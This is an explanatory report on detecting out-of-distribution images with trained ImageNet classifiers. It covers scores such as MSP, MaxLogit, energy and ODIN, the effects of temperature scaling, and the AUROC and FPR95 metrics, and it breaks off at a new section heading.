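# Detecting out-of-distribution images with a trained ImageNet classifier, without its training data or example outliers

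## What does a post-hoc detector do, and what may it look at?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when a model receives a kind of input that its training did not cover. For image classifiers, the usual large-scale setting is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it assigns one of those 1,000 labels to every image, because it has no "none of these" option.

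The 1,000 ImageNet classes include Triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, so the classifier gives a picture of a T-Rex some other label, sometimes with high probability. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,000 images of this sort into a test set, ImageNet-O. They took the larger ImageNet-22K collection, removed the 1,000 classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. The set includes pictures of T-Rexes, the sun's photosphere, and verdigris, the green crust on old copper. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier is usually more confident on images of classes it knows. Detectors rely on that difference, so the images in ImageNet-O are hard for them to detect.

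An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classifier's classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not one of them. A post-hoc detector is a check added to a trained classifier to tell the two apart. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, and it computes one number per image from values the classifier already produces.

### New classes and new styles

An image can differ from the training images by showing a new class, such as a photograph of a T-Rex (semantic shift), or by showing a known class in a new style, such as a pencil drawing of a triceratops (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two as separate axes and uses examples to show why they call for different responses. A system that encounters a bicycle for the first time should flag an unknown concept, while the concern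 at night is that the system will recognise familiar categories less well.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes semantic shift as the usual target of out-of-distribution detection, and the rest of this report focuses on semantic shift. The pencil drawing therefore counts as in-distribution, and a good detector accepts it.

The separation is less clean in practice. Yang and colleagues note that a change in the distribution of classes also changes the distribution of images, since new objects look different. A detector can therefore score well by responding only to the difference in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the detectors of its time largely did this. They performed well when the OOD images looked very unlike the training images, but significantly worse once the test included known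 classes in unfamiliar styles. A high score on a test set of odd-looking images is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

### From the image to the probabilities

Detectors differ mainly in where they tap the classifier, so it helps to follow one image through. The early layers turn the pixels into a vector h, the penultimate features. It has 2,048 entries in the ResNet-50-D network and 768 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, two of the classifiers that Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, compare. The last layer is linear. It multiplies h by a weight matrix W, with one row per class, and adds a vector of constants b:

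z = Wh + b

The 1,000 entries of z are the logits, raw class scores that can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. (Liu and colleagues use the letter z for the features instead, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p = softmax(z), that is, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The p_c are positive and sum to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and that class also has the largest probability.

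If a three-class classifier gives an image the logits 5, 3 and 1, their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. These sum to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. Several of the best-known scores can be computed directly from these numbers. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.87. The largest logit (MaxLogit) is 5. The energy score, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, is 5.14. The entropy score, the negative of the Shannon entropy of the three probabilities, is −0.44.

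### Score, threshold, decision

A post-hoc detector gives each image x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ, usually chosen with the help of ID images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines a rule that accepts the image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise rejects it as OOD. The operator keeps the classifier's label if the image is accepted, and otherwise discards the label or passes the image to a person.

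Throughout this report, a higher score means an image is more likely ID. Some papers use the opposite sign, which changes only how their formulas are read. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) declares an image OOD when its score exceeds the threshold.

The detector evaluates each image separately. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) includes this in its definition of post-hoc. It puts methods that use relations among test images, and therefore need a batch or stream, in a separate class.

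### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare scores using two metrics, which can rank the scores differently. For example, two invented scores might give five ID images and five OOD images the following values.

| Image | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 10 | 10 |
| ID 2 | 9 | 8 |
| ID 3 | 8 | 6 |
| ID 4 | 7 | 5 |
| ID 5 | 3 | 4 |
| OOD 1 | 6 | 9 |
| OOD 2 | 5 | 7 |
| OOD 3 | 4 | 3 |
| OOD 4 | 2 | 2 |
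| OOD 5 | 1 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as the probability that a randomly drawn ID image has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD image. A random score gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score gives 100%. The toy set has 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image has the higher score in 22 of them under score A, an AUROC of 88%, and in 18 under score B, an AUROC of 72%.

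FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the single threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. With five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all five. Score A then needs a threshold of 3, which three of the five OOD images pass, giving an FPR95 of 60%. Score B needs a threshold of 4, which two pass, giving 40%. So A has the better AUROC, but B has the better FPR95. They differ because ID 5 greatly lowers the threshold under score A but causes only three misranked pairs out of 25. An operator willing to reject ID 5 could set A's threshold at 7 and accept no OOD images.

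AUROC and FPR95 can also rank real scores differently. Liu and colleagues compared their own entropy-based score, GEN, with the energy score on a Swin transformer, using ImageNet-O as the OOD images. GEN had a better AUROC (84.45% versus 82.0%) but a worse FPR95 (54.0% versus 45.85%). GEN did better on both measures on the other three test sets in that comparison.

FPR95 is comparable between papers only if they treat the same class as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID images as positive, others treat OOD images as positive, and some don't state their choice. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Under the opposite convention,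 the threshold is set to reject 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected. On the toy set, that gives 20% for score A and 80% for score B, which reverses their ranking. AUROC is the same under either convention.

A detector with a fairly high AUROC can also perform poorly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detector ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. The AUROC was 89.90%, but at the threshold that rejected 5% of the ID images, ODIN still accepted 50.92% of the house numbers.

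Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are. Krumpl and colleagues describe the incoming images as a mixture with an unknown share of OOD images, and the chance that a rejection is correct depends on that share. Suppose it is 1% and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. Out of 10,000 images, the detector then rejects 60 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only about one rejection in nine is correct.

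### Levels of access

The main alternative to working with a finished classifier, as assumed so far, is to change its training. In outlier exposure, the developer adds example OOD images to the training set and, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, pushes the classifier's output on them towards equal probability for every class. This requires a training run and outliers that differ from those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O, whose images come from ImageNet-22K, becomes trivial for a model trained on that collection. The methods covered here do not use outlier exposure.

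The table below sorts scores by the deepest part of the classifier they use for a test image, and separates those that also need training statistics, which are quantities computed beforehand from the training images. It draws mainly on the comparison by Liu and colleagues and the groupings by Krumpl and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues.

| What the detector uses | No training statistics | With training statistics or a fit to ID images |
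|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | MSP, Shannon entropy, GEN | KL Matching (a typical probability vector per class) |
| Logits | MaxLogit, energy | Temperature scaling (a fitted temperature) |
| Penultimate features, last-layer weights | ASH, SCALE | ReAct (a clipping limit), DICE (a selection of weights), Mahalanobis (class means and covariance), KNN and NNGuide (stored training features), SHE (class patterns), fDBD (the mean feature), Residual and ViM (principal directions) |
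| Activations of earlier layers | RankFeat | GRAM (ranges of feature correlations) |
| Gradients | ODIN, GradNorm | |

A detector with access to the probabilities receives only p. Many interfaces do not return the logits from which p is computed. ASH and SCALE prune or rescale the features of the test image and compute new logits from the result, so they need access to the features as well as W and b. ODIN needs the gradient of the largest log-probability with respect to the pixels. It changes the image slightly in the direction that raises that probability, then takes the MSP of the changed image, with the logits divided by a temperature.

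GradNorm is in the last row because of its name and origin, and Krumpl and colleagues list it as their only gradient method. But the formula Liu and colleagues give for it contains no gradient. It multiplies the size of the feature vector by the distance between p and the uniform distribution, so computing it requires only the features and the probabilities.

At test time, KL Matching uses only the classifier's probabilities, as MSP does, and compares them with a template for each class. But obtaining the templates requires running training images through the classifier first, so training statistics need their own column.

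### When the training data is out of reach

ImageNet's training images are easy to get, so a benchmark that forbids their use is simulating a restriction that applies in other settings. Liu and colleagues give the example of commercial classifiers, which are often black boxes and whose training data is probably confidential. A customer who uses such a classifier through an interface sends an image and receives probabilities. That customer can use only the methods in the first row of the table, excluding those in the right-hand column. If the interface returns probabilities for only the five most likely labels, the customer can't compute the full entropy but can still use MSP.

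A company that downloads a model's weights can read the features, compute gradients and use everything else in the middle column. It may still lack the training images. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give another, more practical reason for doing without them, which is that statistics about the training data may no longer be accessible.

A post-hoc detector doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it may still need training data. Mahalanobis distance is post-hoc, yet an owner without training images can't use it because its class means and covariance come from those images. Gupta and colleagues distinguish inference-time methods, which work from the trained model, from calibration-time methods, which first collect feature statistics. ReAct is harder to classify because it clips each feature at a limit taken from measured percentiles.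 Gupta and colleagues list it as an inference-time method with a calibration component, while Liu and colleagues mark it as dependent on training data.

Recent papers still use "post-hoc" in the wide sense. Krumpl and colleagues call all 21 of their detectors post-hoc and use ImageNet's training images wherever a method requires statistics. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score with two other signals. It needs no training, OOD labels or stored features, but it standardises the three signals on ID validation images, so someone with the weights and no images could not run it as published.

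A method can also use example outliers after training, to tune its score's settings. ODIN, for example, needs no training statistics, but Liu and colleagues note that its temperature has to be tuned with OOD samples. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned GEN's two settings on held-out images that included OOD ones, although the formula itself uses only the probabilities.

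## Why is detection harder with 1,000 classes than with ten?

Early research on out-of-distribution detection mostly used small datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on) look quite different from one another. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Many scores that do well on CIFAR-10 do worse on ImageNet, for several reasons.

### Similar classes share the probability

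Suppose a photograph of a Siberian husky gets a logit of 10 for Siberian husky, 9.8 for malamute, 9.5 for Eskimo dog and 0 for each of the other 997 classes. The softmax gives the three breeds probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.25. These similar breeds together hold 98% of the probability, but the MSP is only 0.40.

Suppose a picture of a T-Rex gets a logit of 7 for Triceratops and 0 for everything else. Its MSP is 0.52, so MSP ranks the T-Rex as more likely ID than the husky. MaxLogit ranks them correctly because it scores the husky 10 and the T-Rex 7. A ten-class classifier with a single dog class would not have this problem, because a logit of 10 for "dog" and 0 for the other nine classes would give the husky an MSP above 0.999.

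*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) attributes the weakness of maximum softmax probability (MSP) on large label sets to the difficulty of telling similar classes apart. A low maximum can mean that the image is unfamiliar, or only that its exact class is hard to determine, as with a husky that could be one of several similar breeds. An operator who lowers the threshold to keep such ambiguous images also lets in more OOD images.

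### Small probabilities add up

With 1,000 classes, many negligible probabilities can add up to a large effect on a detection score. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.90 for one class and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 999, about 0.0001 each. The Shannon entropy is 1.02, of which the 999 small probabilities contribute 0.92. An image split evenly between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69, so the entropy score ranks the image with a clear favourite as less familiar.

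The total is also sensitive to small shifts. Raising all 999 low logits by 0.5 lowers the MSP from 0.90 to 0.85 but raises the entropy from 1.02 to 1.50. With only nine other classes at the same logits, the same shift would raise the entropy from 0.01 to 0.02.

Some of this variation may carry information about the image, but there is reason to expect noise, because standard cross-entropy training pushes down a wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. It therefore does little to determine whether a probability should be 0.0001 or 0.00005. GEN avoids the problem by using only the M largest probabilities.

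### More OOD images resemble a known class

Each added class also increases the number of out-of-distribution images that resemble one of the classifier's classes. A dog breed missing from ImageNet resembles dozens of breeds that are in it, whereas a mountain or an apple resembles none of the classes in CIFAR-10.

ImageNet's own validation set contains many such lookalikes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Their annotators confirmed that 655 of these show something outside the label set, covering 522 classes. They marked 54.7% of the 655 as close siblings of the class ImageNet had assigned, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. Other mistakes were less subtle, such as labelling a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, as an electric ray.

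Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 post-hoc scores on each of eight classifiers, and the best combination still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. These images are unusually hard because people accepted them as members of known classes when ImageNet was built, so the figure doesn't apply to OOD images in general. But it does suggest how closely images outside the label set can resemble those inside it. These images also contaminate benchmarks that use the original validation labels, where about 1.3% of the images treated as ID are really OOD.

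Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, also identify densely packed label sets as the setting where post-hoc scores tend to stop improving. By contrast, *NegRefine* (2025) used only ten ImageNet classes as the ID set and reports that ID and OOD images were then easy to separate, so its refinements had little room to improve the results. That result comes from a model that compares images with class names, not from a trained classifier, but it shows that ImageNet photographs are not inherently hard to separate from OOD images.

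### What happens as classes are added

The most direct experiment is in *MOS* by Huang and Li (2021), who trained separate ResNetv2-101 networks on random selections of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class. They tested every network on the same OOD images: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. With MSP as the score, the average FPR95 rose from 17.34% at 50 classes to 76.94% at 1,000. On iNaturalist alone, it rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

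This design holds the architecture, the OOD images and the number of training images per class fixed, but it doesn't separate the number of classes from their similarity. Fifty random ImageNet classes will include only a few dog breeds, while the full set includes all of them. Training a classifier on 50 dog breeds would help separate the two effects. The 50-class task is also easier, so classification accuracy presumably fell as classes were added.

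Huang and Li also tested a remedy that splits the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, artifacts and plants, and gives each group its own softmax with an extra "others" category. An image that lands in "others" in every group is probably OOD. FPR95 on iNaturalist rose by only 4.76 points from the smallest label set to the largest, and the average over the four OOD sets was 39.97% at 1,000 classes. So the error rate doesn't have to reach MSP's level with a large label set. But the remedy requires retraining the last layer, so someone who has only a finished classifier can't use it.

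If that person also has ID images, they can use KL Matching. In Huang and Li's comparison at 1,000 classes, its average FPR95 was 54.30%, against 76.96% for MSP. This fits the husky example, since a three-way split matches the husky class template if huskies usually produce that split.

### MSP and MaxLogit on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues tested MSP and MaxLogit with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Three of their six OOD sets are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every pixel value is −1 or 1) and computer-generated blobs. The other three are photographs of textures and scenes. All values are percentages.

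| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 21 | 4 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 26 | 32 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 68 | 56 |
| LSUN scenes | 75 | 77 | 66 | 63 |
| Places365 scenes | 79 | 83 | 64 | 59 |

The FPR95 columns are not comparable with Huang and Li's figures, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class.

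The paper's main table lists an average AUROC of 84.6% and FPR95 of 44.2% for MSP, and 87.2% and 35.8% for MaxLogit. Judging by the individual results, these averages aren't directly comparable, because the MSP averages leave out the blobs, the one set on which MaxLogit does worse than MSP, while the MaxLogit averages include them. Over all six sets, MaxLogit is still ahead, with an AUROC of about 87% against 84% for MSP and an FPR95 of about 36% against 41%. On the three photographic sets, which are closer to the images a deployed classifier would receive, the average AUROC is only 78% for MSP and 82% for MaxLogit.

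On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between MSP and MaxLogit, with AUROCs of 90.08% and 90.22%. The gap also depends on things other than the number of classes. On a classifier of 365 scene types, MaxLogit led by almost ten points (85.8% versus 76.0%), a wider margin than on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although the OOD sets differed slightly.

A larger-scale test used classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the roughly 22,000-class collection from which ImageNet-O came. The OOD images showed species missing from that collection. Across three architectures, MSP's average AUROC was between 53.7% and 54.7%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and MaxLogit's was between 61.9% and 63.2%. For amphibians and fish, MSP was well below 50%, so the classifiers tended to give unknown species a higher top probability than images of known classes.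 MaxLogit reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as one would expect if the difficulty comes partly from spread-out probability and partly from resemblance to known classes.

### Methods that broke at 1,000 classes

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class means, was one of two methods that worked well on small datasets but gave Hendrycks and colleagues trouble on ImageNet. It requires inverting a covariance matrix, and with 1,000 classes the matrix was so close to non-invertible that the calculation kept returning "not a number" errors.

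Later implementations solved the numerical problem, but the original method still detected poorly. Huang and Li got it to run at 1,000 classes, with an average AUROC of 62.02%, against 79.29% for MSP. It took 145.4 minutes to process 60,000 images, while MSP took 3.1. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of nearly 40 methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 55.44% on near-OOD images, whose classes closely resemble the known ones. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance reached 76.99% there, slightly above MSP. Newer versions that first scale all feature vectors to the same length do better still. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that one of them was the best score on six of their eight classifiers. Modified forms of Mahalanobis distance therefore work at this scale, but they require the training statistics.

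The other method was rotation prediction, which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, alongside its normal task. Hendrycks and colleagues got an AUROC of 59.1% with MSP on such a network and 73.6% with MaxLogit, both worse than without the extra task. Zhang and colleagues had more success, with 76.52% on near-OOD images and 90.00% on far-OOD images, whose classes resemble the known ones only remotely. The poor result was therefore not inevitable. But on near-OOD images, rotation prediction beat MSP by only 0.5 points on ImageNet-1K, compared with 4.7 on CIFAR-10.

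### The same scores on small and large benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the same post-hoc scores on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC in percent, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| MaxLogit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
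| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Classifier | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Classification accuracy | 95.06 | 86.37 | 76.18 |

The ranking of post-hoc scores changes almost completely between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. KNN, which uses the distance to stored training features, is the best post-hoc score on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images but falls below MSP on ImageNet-1K's. ASH is far behind on CIFAR-10 but leads on ImageNet-1K. Results on a small benchmark are therefore a poor basis for choosing a score for ImageNet. ReAct and ASH detect far-OOD images better on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10, so detection does not always get harder with scale.

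The first and last columns differ in much more than the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits and house numbers. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which consists of other ImageNet-21K categories, and the hand-checked NINCO. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets into near and far by content. They found this too ambiguous with 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the ImageNet sets by how hard they were for detectors, which partly explains the low near-OOD results on ImageNet.

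ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share the same OOD images, so they make a better comparison. Going from 200 to 1,000 classes, MSP loses 7.3 points on near-OOD images and 4.9 on far-OOD images, while MaxLogit loses 6.4 and 1.5. MaxLogit's far-OOD lead over MSP grows from 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.0 on ImageNet-200 and 4.3 on ImageNet-1K, which is consistent with probability spreading over similar classes. On near-OOD images, the two scores differ by at most about half a point on all three datasets, so using logits helps little there.

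This comparison doesn't isolate scale either, because the network also changes, from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues keep the architecture fixed in their study because network families differ in their activations and features, and these differences can affect detection independently of training.

Accuracy also falls, from 86.37% to 76.18%, and this matters because classifiers tend to be less confident about images they misclassify. The effect is clearest in FPR95, which requires a detector to accept 95% of ID images. The ImageNet-1K classifier labels only about 76% correctly, so at least 19% of all ID images must be both misclassified and accepted. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 95.06%, a detector could in principle meet the target by accepting only correctly classified images. Accuracy falls partly because there are more classes to confuse, so comparing classifiers with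 equal accuracy would remove some of the effect of having more classes.

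## What does the largest softmax probability reveal, and what does it miss?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the label the classifier would have returned anyway:

S(x) = max_c p_c

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to build OOD test sets from existing datasets.

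Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) both to predict when a classifier will mislabel an image and to recognise images from a different distribution. They found that its value is misleading, but that it ranks images usefully. A small network trained on handwritten digits gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%. MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. A network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, gave photographs of scenes an average MSP of 56%, and the AUROC was 91%. So a threshold such as 90% has no fixed meaning across classifiers.

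### Why an unfamiliar image can get a confident label

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class gives

log MSP = z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term is MaxLogit and the second is the energy score, so log MSP is the difference between the two. Moving z_max inside the sum gives

log MSP = −log(1 + Σ_{j≠max} exp(−(z_max − z_j)))

Only the gaps between the largest logit and the others remain. Adding 10 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged.

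The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a photograph of a triceratops gets a logit of 15 for Triceratops and 5 for each of the other 999 classes, while a picture of a T-Rex gets 5 for Triceratops and −5 for each of the others. The top logit exceeds the rest by 10 in both cases, so both images get an MSP of 0.96, even though the T-Rex produced a much weaker response for Triceratops.

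The largest logit doesn't have to exceed the others by much to give a high MSP. If the other 999 logits are equal, a gap of 6.9 gives an MSP of 50%, 9.1 gives 90% and 11.5 gives 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute confident mistakes to the fast growth of the exponential function, which lets small increases in a logit greatly change the probabilities.

Ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so it also depends only on the gaps between logits. Training widens these gaps on images of the 1,000 classes and includes no images of anything else. If a T-Rex shares the features that distinguish Triceratops from the other classes, such as scaly skin, the gap will be wide for the T-Rex too.

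### Temperature scaling

One way to change MSP without retraining is to divide all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_c(T) = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more equal, and a lower one concentrates them on the top class. Developers mostly use temperature scaling for calibration, that is, to make the probabilities match the observed accuracy. A calibrated classifier correctly labels about 80% of the ID images to which it gives a top probability of 80%. Finding the T that calibrates a classifier requires labelled ID images.

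Changing the temperature never changes an image's predicted label, because the logits stay in the same order. But it can change which of two images has the higher MSP, as in this invented example with four classes.

| | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 | Largest logit minus mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 6, 5, 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.333 | 3.25 |
| Image B | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.310 | 2.25 |

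Image A, such as a photo of a husky, strongly resembles two of the classes, and image B weakly resembles one. B has the higher maximum softmax probability at temperature T = 1, but A has the higher one at T = 10.

At very high temperatures the ranking has a simple form. When z/T is small, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T. Putting this into the softmax, with C classes and a mean logit of z̄, gives

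MSP ≈ (1/C) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

At very high temperatures, every image has an MSP close to 1/C, but the small differences still rank images by their largest logit minus their mean logit. At very low temperatures, the second-largest logit dominates the sum over the gaps, so MSP ranks images by the difference between their two largest logits. In the table, that difference is 1 for image A and 3 for image B. Raising the temperature therefore makes the ranking depend less on the gap between the top two logits and more on how far the largest logit is above the mean.

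*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, contains an equivalent result that uses the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others. This gap is C/(C − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit, so it ranks images the same way. The paper also explains why a high temperature should help. On an ID image, some of the other logits are close to the largest and some are far below it. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog gets a fairly high logit for "cat" and a low one for "truck". On an OOD image, the logits below the largest tend to be closer together. For a given average gap, an uneven spread lowers MSP at ordinary temperatures, which reduces the scores of ID images. This effect shrinks as T grows, and in the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 the benefit levelled off above a temperature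 of about 100.

Someone who receives only probabilities can still change the temperature. Raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives exactly p(T). This requires all 1,000 probabilities, with enough digits to keep the small ones from rounding to zero.

### ODIN

ODIN combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. It processes each test image as follows:

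1. Run the image through the classifier, divide the logits by T and find the largest probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to every pixel value.
3. Shift every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the probability.
4. Run the changed image through the classifier and use its largest probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

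Step 3 in symbols is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

The operator still takes the label from the original image. The technique reverses a well-known attack on classifiers, in which the attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the probability of the correct label. ODIN raises the probability of the top label, whether or not it is correct.

The change raises the score of ID and OOD images alike, so it helps only if ID images gain more. For small ε, log p_max rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum was usually larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images, even among images with the same initial score. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

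On small images, ODIN can achieve a much lower FPR95 than MSP. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and crops of Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD set, it reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was much smaller when the OOD images resembled the ID images. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. For the same network, it reduced FPR95 on the Tiny ImageNet crops from 72.9% to 22.7%.

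These figures also depended on example outliers. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images of the same dataset. In deployment, there is no such sample of the images to come. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared to matter little, which would make it reasonable to reuse settings tuned on other images, but they didn't test this in their main comparison.

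*Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for OOD images in the search for ε. It also replaces the fixed temperature with one that the network learns during training, so the full method can't be applied to a classifier that is already trained.

On ImageNet, ODIN's advantage over MSP was small. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 81.98% over six classifiers and four OOD sets, against 81.55% for MSP, and its FPR95 was 57.44% against 61.51%. They copied the ODIN results from an earlier paper, which had not published its settings. A user without outliers to tune on could set ε to zero and T to 1,000. ODIN then needs no gradients, and its score is in effect the largest logit minus the mean logit.

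### Does calibration change the AUROC?

After finding a good calibration temperature T, a developer can build it into the classifier by dividing the last layer's weights and constants by T. Later users get the calibrated outputs and may have no way of knowing the original logits. This change can affect detection.

Liu and colleagues argue in the main *GEN* paper that monotone transformations of the logits, including temperature scaling, should not affect the AUROC of MSP, MaxLogit and energy. But in the supplement they test five temperatures and find large changes for MSP and energy. The table gives AUROC before the slash and FPR95 after it, both in percent.

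| T | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77.99 / 78.75 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.48 / 35.03 | 89.53 / 38.94 |
| 0.5 | 81.85 / 69.41 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 88.70 / 33.82 | 90.82 / 34.74 |
| 1 | 87.58 / 43.36 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 87.81 / 34.96 | 91.46 / 32.27 |
| 2 | 88.51 / 37.33 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 62.34 / 61.23 | 87.24 / 61.46 |
| 5 | 88.03 / 37.24 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 62.43 / 61.67 | 84.23 / 69.88 |

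These values appear to be for the Swin transformer alone, although the caption in the supplement describes them as averages over six classifiers and four OOD sets. The values at T = 1 match the supplement's results for Swin, while MSP's average over the six classifiers is 81.55%. Other classifiers may have a different best temperature.

The supplement is right about MSP, as the example with images A and B shows. AUROC depends only on how a score orders the images. Dividing by T preserves the order of the logits within each image and of the largest logits across images, so MaxLogit's AUROC cannot change. MSP depends on the gaps between an image's largest logit and each of the others. Temperature changes how much each gap counts, so two images can swap places when there are three or more classes. The main paper's argument holds only for two classes, where each image has one gap and a larger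 gap means a higher MSP at every temperature.

The fall to 77.99% at T = 0.2 fits the low-temperature limit, where MSP depends almost entirely on the two largest logits. A photograph of a dog that could be a husky or a malamute then gets a low score, even if it clearly shows a dog. Rounding may also have contributed to the fall. At T = 0.2, a gap of about 3.5 between the two largest logits is enough to round the probability to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and MSP cannot rank images that all score 1.

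Energy, by contrast, fails at high temperatures. The log-sum-exp of the scaled logits then approaches a constant plus the mean logit divided by T, and the mean is a poor indicator of whether an image is familiar. With 1,000 classes in the sum, a temperature of 2 was apparently high enough for this to happen. At low temperatures, the log-sum-exp is close to the largest logit divided by T, so energy's results are close to MaxLogit's.

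Raising T from 1 to 2 improved MSP's AUROC by less than a point but lowered its FPR95 by six points. GEN, with its settings unchanged, was the best of the four scores at T = 1 but fell behind MSP at T = 2. So a comparison made on a classifier's original outputs may not hold after calibration.

### Images the classifier gets wrong

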